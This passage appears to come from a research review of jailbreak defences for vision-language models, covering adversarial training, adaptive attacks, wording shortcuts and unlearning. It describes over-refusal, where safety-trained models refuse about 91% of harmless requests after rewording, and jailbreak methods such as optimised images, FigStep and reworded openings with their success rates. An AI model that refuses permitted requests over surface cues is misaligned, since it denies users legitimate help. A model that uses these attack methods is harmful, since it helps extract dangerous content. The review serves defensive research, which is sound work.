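| with Robust-VLGuard | 30.3 | 43.6 | 42.3 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 26.7 | 34.8 | 44.1 |
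| with VLGuard | 17.5 | 41.3 | 43.7 |
| with Robust-VLGuard | 26.9 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

Noise alone made all three original models more toxic. Strong noise also raised the toxicity rate of newer models, from 36.8% to 46.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 43.9% to 54.0% for InternVL2.5-8B.

InternVL2-8B shows the over-defensiveness mentioned earlier. After VLGuard training, it gave slightly fewer toxic responses to clean images than after Robust-VLGuard training, but its MM-Vet score fell by 17.0 points. The published table lists the drop as 7.0, which does not match the scores beside it. After Robust-VLGuard training, the score fell by only 3.7 points and the model was more robust to noise.

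It is unclear how much of this the noise explains, because the two recipes also differ in their safety examples, their general answers and possibly which parameters they train. A version of Robust-VLGuard without noise would have isolated the noise's effect, but the published ablations vary only the share of safety data and the number of epochs. The researchers chose both settings using the same two benchmarks, which makes the final scores slightly optimistic.

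### Why random noise is a weak substitute

Random noise and a deliberate search differ greatly in strength, even when the noise looks worse to the eye. Suppose, as a simplification, that the loss changes in proportion to each colour value, with slopes $g_1,\dots,g_d$. A searched change can push every value in the harmful direction, while random pushes mostly cancel out:

$$\text{searched rise} = \epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|g_i|, \qquad \text{typical random effect} = \sigma\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i^2}$$

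If all the slopes have the same size, the ratio of the searched change's effect to the noise's effect is $(\epsilon/\sigma)\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 338{,}688$, a bound of 8/255 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the searched change is about 180 times as effective, although the noise typically moves each pixel further. Real models are not linear and some pixels matter more than others, so the true ratio will differ, but the gap is large enough that even a substantial correction would not close it.

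The results on optimised images fit this. With changes of up to 32/255, InternVL2 gave toxic responses 70.6% of the time after training on Robust-VLGuard, LLaVA 62.5% and MiniGPT-4 53.7%. On LLaVA, the optimised image raised the rate by 18.9 points after Robust-VLGuard training and by 20.1 points after VLGuard training, which used no noise, so noise training hardly reduced the effect of the optimisation.

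On MiniGPT-4, training cut the rate from 34.8% to 16.0% on clean pictures, but only from 59.4% to 53.7% on optimised ones. Running each picture through a separate cleaning program first brought the rates back to roughly their clean-image levels.

### Training the projection layer and language model together

Lu and colleagues keep the inner search and apply it to both images and text. They now call their method E²AT, but the figures here come from the March 2025 version, when it was called ProEAT.

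The method starts with the projection layer. The inner step looks for pixel changes that move the layer's output vectors as far as possible, and the outer step trains the layer to undo the movement:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{proj}} = \big\|F(I+\delta) - F(I)\big\|_2^2$$

where $F$ is the layer's output for a picture. A layer that gave every picture the same vectors would bring this loss to zero, and the model could then no longer tell pictures apart. The loss therefore cannot be the whole of the training.

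The joint stage updates the projection layer and the language model at the same time. One loss rewards refusals when both the picture and the written request have been altered to produce a harmful answer, and another rewards correct answers to ordinary questions. The weights adjust themselves according to recent averages of the two losses, $m_{\text{adv}}$ and $m_{\text{ord}}$:

$$w_{\text{adv}} = \frac{m_{\text{adv}}}{m_{\text{adv}}+m_{\text{ord}}}, \qquad w_{\text{ord}} = \frac{m_{\text{ord}}}{m_{\text{adv}}+m_{\text{ord}}}$$

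If the refusal loss has averaged 3 and the ordinary loss 1, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so training concentrates on the task with the higher average loss.

Lu and colleagues add a third term meant to keep the model close to a reference model. As written, this term equals $\alpha$ times the difference between the current model's weighted loss and the reference model's. The reference model's losses do not depend on the parameters being trained. With the loss weights held fixed at each step, the term therefore only multiplies the gradient by $1+\alpha$, which would have the same effect as a larger learning rate.

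The harmful training data consisted of 520 AdvBench requests paired with altered photographs from ImageNet, a general image collection. The bound on changes to the images was 8/255, and the search for altered text ran for 20 iterations. Lu and colleagues tested three models on JailBreakV-28K, a collection of 28,000 ready-made attacks. They used a model based on LLaVA to judge the responses, a weaker judge than most other studies used.

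| Attack success (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | with VLGuard | with E²AT | Bunny-1.0-4B | with E²AT | mPLUG-Owl2 | with E²AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: logic | 64 | 5 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 59 | 1 |
| Text: persuasion | 25 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 26 | 2 |
| Text: templates | 69 | 50 | 8 | 46 | 1 | 69 | 14 |
| Words in image (FigStep) | 36 | 0 | 18 | 42 | 0 | 32 | 14 |
| Image related to request | 32 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 31 | 3 |
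| Average | 45.2 | 11.2 | 5.4 | 26.6 | 0.2 | 43.4 | 6.8 |

Accuracy on LLaVA-Bench, a set of ordinary questions about pictures, rose from 54.5% to 57.7% for LLaVA but fell by 0.7 points for Bunny and 3.5 points for mPLUG-Owl2.

Lu and colleagues report that E²AT outperformed other defences by an average of 34%. On LLaVA, however, its lead over VLGuard was 5.8 points and came from template attacks, which wrap a harmful request in longer text. VLGuard did better on FigStep. VLGuard's training pictures often contain harmful words, while E²AT's are photographs with slightly altered pixels, so each method was stronger on inputs closer to its own training data.

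The results for image attacks are also unstable. Three experiments seem to use the same LLaVA model, with the same accuracy of 57.7%, but report different attack success rates. FigStep succeeded 18%, 4% and 7% of the time, and attacks using images related to the request succeeded 0%, 16% and 27% of the time. A ten-point difference between two versions of the method is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

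E²AT lowered FigStep's success rate in all three experiments, although FigStep's images lie far outside the bound on pixel changes used in training. The refusals in the training data are a more likely cause than the altered pixels. When Lu and colleagues trained LLaVA to give one fixed refusal instead of varied ones written by GPT-4, FigStep's success rate was zero. However, the model also gave the fixed refusal to legitimate questions, and its accuracy fell to 50.5%.

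In an ablation on Bunny, one epoch of training without altered images left the success rate of template attacks at 45%, almost the same as in the original model, while training without altered text reduced it to 7%. This is the reverse of what one would expect, since template attacks are written text. The result may be due to chance variation between training runs, which repeating the runs would reveal.

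Lu and colleagues used one or more A800 GPUs. They compare training times by the size of bubbles in a chart and describe the computational overhead as comparable to that of existing methods. The inner search, which VLGuard training does not have, is still the most compute-intensive part, because each of its iterations needs at least one pass through the model before any parameters change.

### Searching among embeddings

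*Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeMLLM, a method that places one group of adjustable vectors before the written request, where a picture would normally go, and another group after it. The inner step changes these vectors directly instead of searching through pixels and words. This takes less computation because it skips the image encoder and the slow search over possible words.

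Writing $P$ for the added vectors, $r$ for a refusal and $c$ for the opening words of a compliant answer, the outer step minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}} = -\log p(r \mid P, q)\; -\; \lambda \log \sigma\big(\log p(r \mid P,q) - \log p(c \mid P,q)\big)$$

The first term makes the refusal $r$ likely, and the second makes it more likely than the compliant answer $c$. The second term works much like direct preference optimisation, but without a reference model. The inner step minimises the same expression with $r$ and $c$ exchanged. Yin and colleagues found that only lowering the probability of the refusal could make the model write nonsense, so their attack compares the two answers.

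Training updates LoRA parameters in the language model and in the adapter that connects it to the image encoder, again with a loss on ordinary picture questions. The number of added vectors and search steps, rather than a bound on pixels, limits the inner search. The vectors can take values that no real picture or word would produce, so this training may cover attacks that a pixel search would miss, but some of it may be wasted on inputs that no attacker could send.

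Yin and colleagues tested six models against six kinds of attack that used images, text or both. They assumed attackers had the fine-tuned parameters and could compute gradients from them. They report that the method defended effectively while preserving performance on ordinary inputs.

### Stored attacks and adaptive attacks

Xu and colleagues' optimised images have already raised the problem of stored attacks: fine-tuning may move a model's weaknesses elsewhere without removing them. If $A(\theta,\delta)$ is the attack success rate of change $\delta$ against parameters $\theta$, then for any stored change within the bound

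$$A(\theta_{\text{new}}, \delta_{\text{old}}) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} A(\theta_{\text{new}}, \delta)$$

Testing the fine-tuned model on stored altered images gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. An adaptive attack, which repeats the search against the fine-tuned model, usually comes closer to the maximum, but it is still a lower limit because the search may miss the best change. A low jailbreak rate is stronger evidence of robustness if the search was long, started from several points and used knowledge of the defence.

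In the VLGuard paper, Zong and colleagues optimised images against the fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B models themselves, with a perturbation bound of 16/255, and used a toxicity classifier to judge the outputs.

| Toxic responses (%) | Ordinary image | Image optimised against that model | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5-7B | 39.01 | 49.05 | 10.04 |
| Mixed VLGuard training | 19.33 | 41.50 | 22.17 |
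| Post-hoc VLGuard training | 15.17 | 37.90 | 22.73 |

The fine-tuned models stayed less toxic than the original, but post-hoc training lowered the toxicity rate by only 11 points against optimised images, compared with nearly 24 points with ordinary images. An attacker could raise the post-hoc model's rate back to 37.90%, almost that of the original model with no attack. Yin and colleagues likewise found that a VLGuard-trained LLaVA resisted FigStep but failed against two attacks that used its gradients, one through the picture and one through the text.

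The studies differ in which kind of test they ran:

| Study and model | Changes in training | Attacks optimised again after training? | Attack success before → after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 | None | Apparently not | 79.92 → 16.50 |
| Zong and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B, post-hoc | None | Yes | 49.05 → 37.90 |
| *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, MiniGPT-4-13B | Random noise | Unclear | 59.4 → 53.7 |
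| Lu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B, main test | Searched pixels and text | No | 45.2 → 5.4 |
| Lu and colleagues, LLaVA, adaptive test | Searched pixels and text | Yes | 68 to 100 → 2 to 8 |

The rows do not rank the methods because the judges and requests differ. The main text of *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* does not specify whether the researchers made the images for the fine-tuned models. If they did, noise training did not stop a fresh search; otherwise, it did not stop even images made for a different version of the model.

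Lu and colleagues' adaptive test is the best evidence here that adversarial training helps. They ran three attacks 100 times each, assuming the attacker knew the defence. Successes fell from 68 to 2 for a combined attack on picture and text, from 98 to 8 for a search for text to add to the request, and from 100 to 8 for a genetic search over text. Eight successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%.

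These reductions are large, but two of the three attacks work through text, and the model was trained against the same kind of text search. A harder test would use a larger pixel bound than in training and give the attacker many more steps. If the success rate stayed low even when the attacker could change the picture almost without limit, the most likely explanation would be that the attacker's search was faulty.

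### Audio, video and longer conversations

All the fine-tuning studies above trained and tested models on pictures and text. Whether the protection extends to other inputs depends first on which parameters the fine-tuning changed.

Audio normally enters a multimodal model through its own encoder and projection layer. Fine-tuning only the image encoder, as *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* did for two of its models, therefore cannot affect a spoken request that comes without a picture. E²AT and SafeMLLM train the language model, which also processes spoken requests, so their protection might carry over to speech. SafeMLLM's added vectors are also not specific to pictures.

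Transfer between text and pictures gives some idea of how refusals might carry over to speech. In Zong and colleagues' experiments, training on text-only refusals barely helped against FigStep, while training on VLGuard's pictures also made the model refuse far more written requests. But in Lu and colleagues' tests, the VLGuard-trained LLaVA still failed against half of the template attacks. Refusals thus transferred much better to plain requests in another form than to disguised ones. The same may be true of spoken requests, but a speech encoder also adds weaknesses of its own, because an attacker can alter a sound wave in small steps, as with pixels. Researchers have begun adversarial training on speech for this reason.

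Video is closer to the training data because many models process it as a series of frames through the image encoder, so better handling of single images should help with each frame. But sixteen frames give an attacker sixteen times as many colour values to alter as one frame. A video may also be harmful because of the order of events, even if every frame looks innocent, and training on separate images gives the model no practice at recognising this.

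Two defences for video do not change the model's parameters. *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video Driven Prompting* (2026), mainly a study of attacks, also proposes standing instructions written for video and reports that they work substantially better than safeguards designed for still images. The other defence, from D'Incà and colleagues, strengthens the refusal direction. Both results suggest that models can recognise more harm in video than they act on by default. Neither measures what fine-tuning on still images would achieve.

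Conversations of several turns change the inner problem itself. With a single input, the search looks for one change $\delta$. In a conversation, the attacker chooses each message after reading the earlier replies:

$$q_t = a(q_1, y_1, \dots, q_{t-1}, y_{t-1})$$

where $q_t$ is the message at turn $t$, $y_t$ the model's reply, and $a$ the attacker's strategy. The worst case is now the worst strategy, and the replies it responds to change whenever the model's parameters change. Noise training, E²AT and SafeMLLM do not search over strategies. Even reworking a single request after each failure often worked against Zong and colleagues' post-hoc model.

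A conversation can also become dangerous without an attacker. The refusals VLGuard teaches on single turns did not carry over to Deng and colleagues' everyday exchanges, where this happened. Adversarial training on single requests would probably have the same limitation, since it also teaches the model either to refuse or to comply.

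## Shortcuts in the training data, over-refusal and unlearning

A model learns to refuse from whatever separates the refused training requests from the answered ones. That should be harmfulness, but the requests may also differ in wording. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) found a difference in wording in the VLGuard training data. Changing the opening of a harmful request often made VLGuard-trained models answer it, and a similar change made them refuse nine out of ten harmless requests.

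As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning, which is meant to remove a harmful capability rather than teach the model to refuse. Their unlearned models were much less sensitive to wording, but the best one mostly replied to harmful requests with irrelevant text, which makes its low attack success rate harder to interpret.

### How a shortcut forms

Supervised fine-tuning rewards the right response, regardless of which feature of the input the model uses to choose it. Chen and colleagues counted the opening words of VLGuard's requests. One common word opens more than 80% of the harmless questions and another appears only in harmful requests, although neither word has anything to do with harm.

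If $n_{\text{refuse}}(w)$ and $n_{\text{answer}}(w)$ are the numbers of refused and answered training requests that open with the word $w$, the share refused is

$$P(\text{refuse}\mid w) = \frac{n_{\text{refuse}}(w)}{n_{\text{refuse}}(w)+n_{\text{answer}}(w)}$$

Among requests that open with a given word, the share that are harmful is 1 if the word opens only harmful requests. VLGuard has about 1,000 ordinary answers and 2,000 refusals. If a common word opened 800 of the answered requests and 100 of the refused ones, the share would be 11%, and a model that always answered requests opening with that word would be right 89% of the time.

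Once the model has learned the shortcut, training does less to teach it anything harder. If we treat the response as a single choice between refusing and answering, and the model gives the right option probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$. Its gradient with respect to the model's score for that option has size $1-p$, so it is five times as large at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.9$. If the opening word alone is enough to bring most examples to 0.9, those examples do little to teach the model to use the picture or the meaning of the request.

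VLGuard pairs each harmless picture with both a harmless and a harmful request. The wording of the request is therefore a more useful clue, because the picture alone doesn't determine whether the model should refuse.

### The effect of rewording

Chen and colleagues rewrote VLGuard's harmful test requests to open the way its harmless questions usually do, and rewrote harmless requests to open like harmful ones. To score the harmful requests, they set aside refusals and had Qwen2.5-VL-7B judge whether each remaining answer was relevant to the request. They counted every relevant answer as a successful attack.

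| LLaVA-1.5-7B (%) | Attack success, original wording | One rewording | Any of three rewordings | Harmless requests refused, original wording | One rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 64.25 | 74.43 | 90.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Mixed VLGuard training | 0.23 | 24.66 | 54.98 | 4.48 | 91.76 |
| Post-hoc VLGuard training | 0.23 | 25.34 | 46.83 | 2.69 | 90.83 |

For the model with mixed training, the fairest comparison is between 0.23% and 24.66%, since both allow one try per request. The 54.98% is the share of requests for which at least one of three versions works. Elsewhere the paper gives 29% for a single rewording, which is close to the share of replies that were not refusals, including irrelevant replies.

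The attack figures probably overstate how often the model gave harmful help. The judge was told to assess whether an answer was detailed, well written and on topic, but not whether it was harmful. The same rewording raised the success rate by ten points before any safety training, so the reworded versions may simply have been easier to answer.

The refusal rates for harmless requests do not depend on that judge. Before safety training, LLaVA refused 0.36% of these requests with either wording, so the new wording did not increase refusals by itself. After mixed training, LLaVA refused 4.48% with the original wording and 91.76% with the new wording, which is 25 and 512 refusals on the 558 harmless test images.

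The weakness also appeared on other benchmarks. When an attack counted as successful if any of three rewordings worked, the attack success rate for the model with mixed training rose from zero to 20% on FigStep and from 0.60% to 48.81% on MM-SafetyBench. The near-zero rates that Zong and colleagues reported therefore depended partly on how the test requests began.

### Evidence that the wording is the cause

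Any rewording might confuse a model, so Chen and colleagues also paraphrased the harmful requests without the critical opening word. These control paraphrases remained ineffective, so the result depended on that particular word rather than on a general weakness to unfamiliar phrasing.

They then tested the words directly by replacing one word of the request at a time with a blank placeholder and measuring how likely the model with mixed training was to refuse. Masking the word linked to ordinary answers sharply raised the probability of refusal for harmful requests, while masking the word linked to refusals lowered it for harmless ones.

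Masking shows that the fine-tuned model relies on these words, but not where it learned to do so. Two comparisons suggest that it learned this from the fine-tuning data. The rewording did not change how often the untuned LLaVA refused harmless requests. In a LLaVA trained on SPA-VL's preference pairs instead of VLGuard, the word that had led the VLGuard model to answer raised refusals of harmless requests from about 39% to 79%. The word's meaning does not easily explain why it had opposite effects in models with different training data.

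The account is less convincing as a way to predict which words will affect refusals. In VLGuard, the word that weakened refusals was common in answered requests. In the SPA-VL model, a word that rarely opened training requests raised attack success from about 12% to nearly 30%. Chen and colleagues attribute both effects to word frequency, but a common word and a rare one can hardly work in the same way.

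Adding random noise, blurring the picture or altering its colours made little difference. Reworded attacks still succeeded against the model with mixed training 54% to 55% of the time, and the model still refused about 91% of harmless requests. Training on noisy pictures, as in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, is therefore unlikely to remove this shortcut.

A more direct remedy would be to rewrite the training data so that each opening is equally common in harmful and harmless requests. Chen and colleagues did not include this in their comparison. They trained a model after filtering unsafe examples out of LLaVA's original data, but harmful requests succeeded 65.66% of the time, no better than before. Because the filtering added no refusals, this result does not show whether refusal training on balanced data would avoid the shortcut.

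### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal as the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. As with XSTest and MOSSBench, that share depends heavily on which requests they choose. The model with mixed training refused 4.48% of VLGuard's harmless questions in their original wording, but it refused 68.68% of SPA-VL's, compared with 14.72% for the untuned model on the same SPA-VL questions. VLGuard's own test therefore missed most of the over-refusal, which appeared even without deliberately reworded questions.

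Guo and colleagues had seen something similar in 2024. When they asked VLGuard-trained models for ordinary descriptions of VLGuard's harmless pictures, the models tended strongly to refuse. The shortcut could plausibly explain this, since a plain instruction to describe a picture begins differently from most of the questions these models had learned to answer, but they did not test that explanation.

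Guo and colleagues also used requests from MM-SafetyBench with the harmful content removed, sometimes with a blank picture attached. Refusals were again common. Some of these requests no longer made sense without their original pictures, and refusing an unanswerable question is not over-refusal, so they relied mainly on the change in refusals after safety training.

Attaching an image, even a blank one, can make a model refuse a harmless request. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) compared how often models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B refused the same harmless written requests with and without a blank image. The three sets of 100 requests ranged from neutral instructions to borderline requests, which were harmless but concerned sensitive subjects. The blank image did not increase refusals of neutral requests, but it greatly increased refusals of borderline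 ones.

In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), models describe pictures that contain either harmful or harmless written instructions. The FigStep tests lacked the harmless kind. The benchmark also alters the pictures slightly to check whether a model responds consistently. A low attack success rate on FigStep would be more informative if the model also rarely refused the harmless pictures in DUAL-Bench.

Researchers also differ on what counts as a refusal. The judge in *CSR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that measures over-refusal alongside safety, counts any indication that a model is unwilling or unable to do a harmless task as a refusal. A model that truthfully reports that it cannot read a blurred sign would therefore count as refusing.

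Rules that search for refusal phrases can cause a different error, which is to count an answer as a refusal because it contains an apology. When Guo and colleagues instructed three models to apologise after answering, the measured refusal rate on MM-Vet's ordinary tasks rose from zero to nearly 100%. One of the models, InternVL2, lost only a little accuracy, so it was still answering the questions.

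### Two unlearning losses

Refusal training links harmful requests to a particular kind of answer. Chen and colleagues instead used two losses that push the model away from its old behaviour without specifying a refusal. Both came from work on language models.

The first is negative preference optimisation (NPO). It resembles direct preference optimisation with only the rejected answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_u}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

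Here $D_u$ is the set of unsafe examples, $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an unsafe example $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to it. The loss falls as the trained model's probability drops relative to the copy's. NPO normally lowers the probability of stored harmful answers, but Chen and colleagues supplied only the harmful questions, to move the model away from the original's predictions for them.

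The loss also limits how hard it pushes. Writing $\rho = \pi_\theta(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2\rho^\beta}{1+\rho^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

The fraction is 1 at the start, when both models are the same. With $\beta = 0.6$, the value Chen and colleagues used, it falls to about 0.12 once the harmful answer's probability is a hundredth of its original value. Gradient ascent, which simply trains the model to make a harmful answer less likely, keeps the weight at 1 however unlikely the answer has become, so it can go on damaging the model long after the harmful answer has disappeared.

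The second loss, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), acts on hidden states:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_u}\big[\|M_\theta(x)-c\,v\|_2^2\big]$$

$M_\theta(x)$ stands for the hidden states at chosen layers, $v$ is a random vector, and $c$ sets its length. Training moves the hidden states for unsafe inputs towards the scaled random vector, so that later layers have little useful information for building an answer. Chen and colleagues used layers 4 to 6 and set $c$ to 10. Each training input combined a harmful question with a harmful answer from the original LLaVA.

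Either loss on its own could ruin the model, so a second part of the objective preserves its ability:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_u + \gamma\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}^{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big[\|M_\theta(x)-M_{\text{ref}}(x)\|_2^2\big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_u$ is one of the two unlearning losses, and $D_r$ contains harmless examples from VLGuard and LLaVA's original training data. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}$ is the usual supervised loss on the answers in $D_r$. For RMU, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ keeps the hidden states for harmless inputs close to those of the original model. Chen and colleagues added the supervised loss because using only the ability-preserving terms from language-model unlearning often made training unstable or caused the model to collapse.

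Unlearning still depends on safety labels, because someone has to sort the examples into unsafe and harmless sets, although it has been described as label-free and neither of its losses contains a refusal. Both sets come from VLGuard, so they still differ in wording. A model could therefore learn to scramble its hidden states whenever a prompt opens with particular words, just as it could learn to refuse.

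### What replaced the harmful answers

When harmful requests were reworded, attacks succeeded much less often after unlearning than after refusal training. The reply types below are for harmful requests in their original wording.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B (%) | Successful attacks | Irrelevant replies | Refusals | Attack success, one rewording | Any of three | Harmless requests refused after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
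| Before safety training | 64.25 | 30.09 | 5.66 | 74.43 | 90.27 | 0.36 |
| Mixed VLGuard training | 0.23 | 0.00 | 99.77 | 24.66 | 54.98 | 91.76 |
| NPO | 2.49 | 46.42 | 51.09 | 6.99 | 12.92 | 11.69 |
| RMU | 1.29 | 93.96 | 4.75 | 5.06 | 10.18 | 7.56 |

The attack success rate against RMU rose from 1.29% with the original requests to 10.18% when any of three rewordings could succeed. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 1.8 points on three visual question-answering benchmarks and hardly changed on a fourth. Results for a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA were similar.

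Chen and colleagues' headline results are reductions of up to 60.27% in attack success and over 84.20% in unnecessary refusals. Both figures are percentage-point differences from models with refusal training, measured on reworded prompts. For example, the figure for unnecessary refusals is the difference between 91.76% and 7.56%.

However, RMU refused only 4.75% of harmful requests and answered 93.96% with text that the judge classed as irrelevant. Irrelevant text does not help an attacker, so counting it as safe is reasonable. But someone who asks a dangerous question in good faith gets no warning or explanation, and may not realise that the model has withheld anything. If every response without a refusal counted as a successful attack, the attack success rate would be about 95%.

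The 1.29% figure also depends on how well the judge identifies irrelevant answers. Its instructions class vague and poorly written answers as irrelevant, along with nonsense, so a clumsy answer that still contained harmful information could pass as safe. The judge also classified 30.09% of LLaVA's replies as irrelevant before any unlearning.

The main gap is that the over-refusal test did not count irrelevant replies to reworded harmless requests. The RMU model refused 7.56% of these requests, and an even smaller share of harmful ones. If rewording had made it treat harmless requests as harmful, it would probably have produced irrelevant text instead of refusing. The low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that RMU avoided the shortcut. On question-answering benchmarks, the model still gave useful answers to most ordinary questions, but those questions were not reworded to trigger the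 problem.

NPO is somewhat easier to assess because it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.51% to 11.69% after rewording, far less than with either kind of VLGuard training. This suggests that unlearning weakened the shortcut, though irrelevant replies could hide part of the effect here too.

Chen and colleagues also added an optimised suffix to the harmful requests. The attack succeeded 5.54% of the time after mixed training, 3.87% after NPO and 2.26% after RMU. They had optimised the suffix against the original LLaVA, using one picture and one request, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the trained models would withstand a new suffix optimised against them.

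### Unlearning from text alone

Chen and colleagues unlearned from pictures and text together. If harmful capabilities lie mainly in the language model, written examples might be enough. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested this by training only LoRA parameters in the language model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.5\,\ell(x_h,y_h)+\ell(x_h,y_r)+\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_n)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_n)\big)$$

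where $\ell(x,y) = -\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The first term uses gradient ascent to make a harmful answer $y_h$ to a harmful request $x_h$ less likely. The second makes a fixed refusal $y_r$ more likely. The third keeps the model's predictions for a normal input $x_n$ close to those of the original model. This method therefore does include refusal training, unlike the two losses in *Safety Mirage*.

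Chakraborty and colleagues compared it with unlearning and refusal training on multimodal data. Each cell below gives the attack success rate measured first with Llama Guard, then with a refusal-phrase rule. Jailbreak in Pieces combines innocuous text with an image that carries the harm, and miniJailBreakV is a small part of JailBreakV-28K.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B (%) | Written requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV | Training time (hours) |
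|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.22 / 48.44 | 75.69 / 90.97 | 37.50 / 66.43 | – |
| Text-only unlearning | 6.00 / 3.56 | 7.52 / 7.97 | 1.79 / 5.07 | 2.2 |
| Unlearning on FigStep | 11.11 / 31.56 | 28.47 / 43.75 | 21.03 / 33.38 | 14.7 |
| Refusal training on FigStep | 15.11 / 43.33 | 61.11 / 89.58 | 38.22 / 58.57 | 13.7 |
| Refusal training on JailBreakV | 9.78 / 24.44 | 7.86 / 8.33 | 6.79 / 0.00 | 14.3 |

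The figures support the paper's claim that text-only unlearning lowered attack success to below 8%. The claim that it preserved usefulness is only partly right. Accuracy on questions about pictures stayed at about 68%, but an automatic score for the quality of written answers fell from 0.49 to 0.31. On LLaVA-1.6 that score fell only slightly, from 1.25 to 1.20.

Chakraborty and colleagues also conclude that multimodal data offers no benefit for unlearning. Their experiment does not establish this, because their multimodal unlearning used only FigStep's narrow set of pictures, while the text data covered many kinds of harm. Refusal training on the more varied JailBreakV did nearly as well as text-only unlearning on both image tests, although one of those tests came from the same collection as the training data. As Chakraborty and colleagues say, the variety of harms seems to matter more than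 whether the examples include pictures.

These results seem to conflict with those of Zong and colleagues, who found that training on text-only refusals barely helped against FigStep. Chakraborty and colleagues did not compare unlearning with text-only refusal training, so the improvement could come from the unlearning term, the training data or other settings. They also did not report how their text-unlearned model performed on FigStep.

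Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, ran that missing test. Training with the same kind of loss on text examples alone cut FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 86% to 1%. The rate also fell below 5% on InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, which combine images and text differently. Text-only training can therefore protect against at least one image attack, although Zong and colleagues' version did not.

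The protection was much weaker when Balaji and colleagues presented harmful text in pictures with more varied styles. The table gives the share of replies without a refusal, followed by the share that Llama Guard 4 judged unsafe. CrossInf, their improved method, limits unlearning to the parts of the language model with the most influence on the other type of input.

| Pictures of harmful text (%) | Text-only unlearning | CrossInf, best setting for this test | CrossInf, setting chosen for the other tests |
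|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.2 / 16.3 | 47.1 / 0.0 | 62.5 / 0.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 57.7 / 19.2 | 13.5 / 0.0 | 63.5 / 0.0 |
| IDEFICS-9B | 64.4 / 39.4 | 3.8 / 0.0 | 22.1 / 0.0 |

Balaji and colleagues say that these pictures recovered most of the unlearned behaviour. That conclusion depends on counting every reply without a refusal, including nonsense, as recovered behaviour. Llama Guard gives much lower figures, but these are probably too low. Compared with human ratings, it missed 49% of harmful replies overall and 74% of those from unlearned models. The true rates are probably between the two.

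The same weakness in the judge makes CrossInf's zeros less impressive. Its large reductions in replies without a refusal also depend on choosing each model's best setting on this same test. With the settings from the other tests, InstructBLIP refused slightly less often with CrossInf than with ordinary unlearning.

LLaVA resisted FigStep almost completely but failed to refuse most of the new pictures, so it cannot have been refusing every picture of text. Because FigStep's typed instructions hardly vary, the model may have learned to refuse those instead of reading the pictures, which would be another shortcut. Balaji and colleagues did not test this explanation.

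Their analysis of LLaVA's hidden states suggests that the unlearning was shallow. They used a similarity score, which equals 1 when nothing has changed, to compare the hidden states before and after training. For harmful pictures the score was 0.95, even though FigStep's success rate had fallen to 1%. The model had learned to respond differently to nearly the same internal information, so the harmful knowledge was probably still there.

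Balaji and colleagues also reversed the experiment, using pictures for unlearning and then testing the models with 72 written requests. The share of replies without a refusal fell from 95.2% to 3.1% for InstructBLIP, but only from 73.6% to 40.3% for LLaVA. Some of the requests were academic or industrial questions that a safe model could reasonably answer, so the ideal share is above zero.

Responses to the written requests changed only when the language model was trained. Changing just the image encoder had no effect on them, which supports the earlier inference that Xu and colleagues' encoder-only training did not affect text-only jailbreaks.

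### Changing what the model unlearns

*JPU* (2026), which studies text-only models, argues that unlearning from a fixed dataset leaves a model vulnerable to attacks developed later. Its method repeatedly searches for inputs that jailbreak the current model and trains the model on them. This makes unlearning more like adversarial training, and the protection still depends on which inputs the search can find.

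*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies unlearning to shortcuts that cause hallucination, such as reporting an absent object because it usually appears with the background shown. The method collects pictures with the familiar background but without the object, and uses NPO or a similar loss to make the mistaken answer less likely. Pictures of the object without that background help preserve correct answers. The paper reports fewer such errors on models including Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

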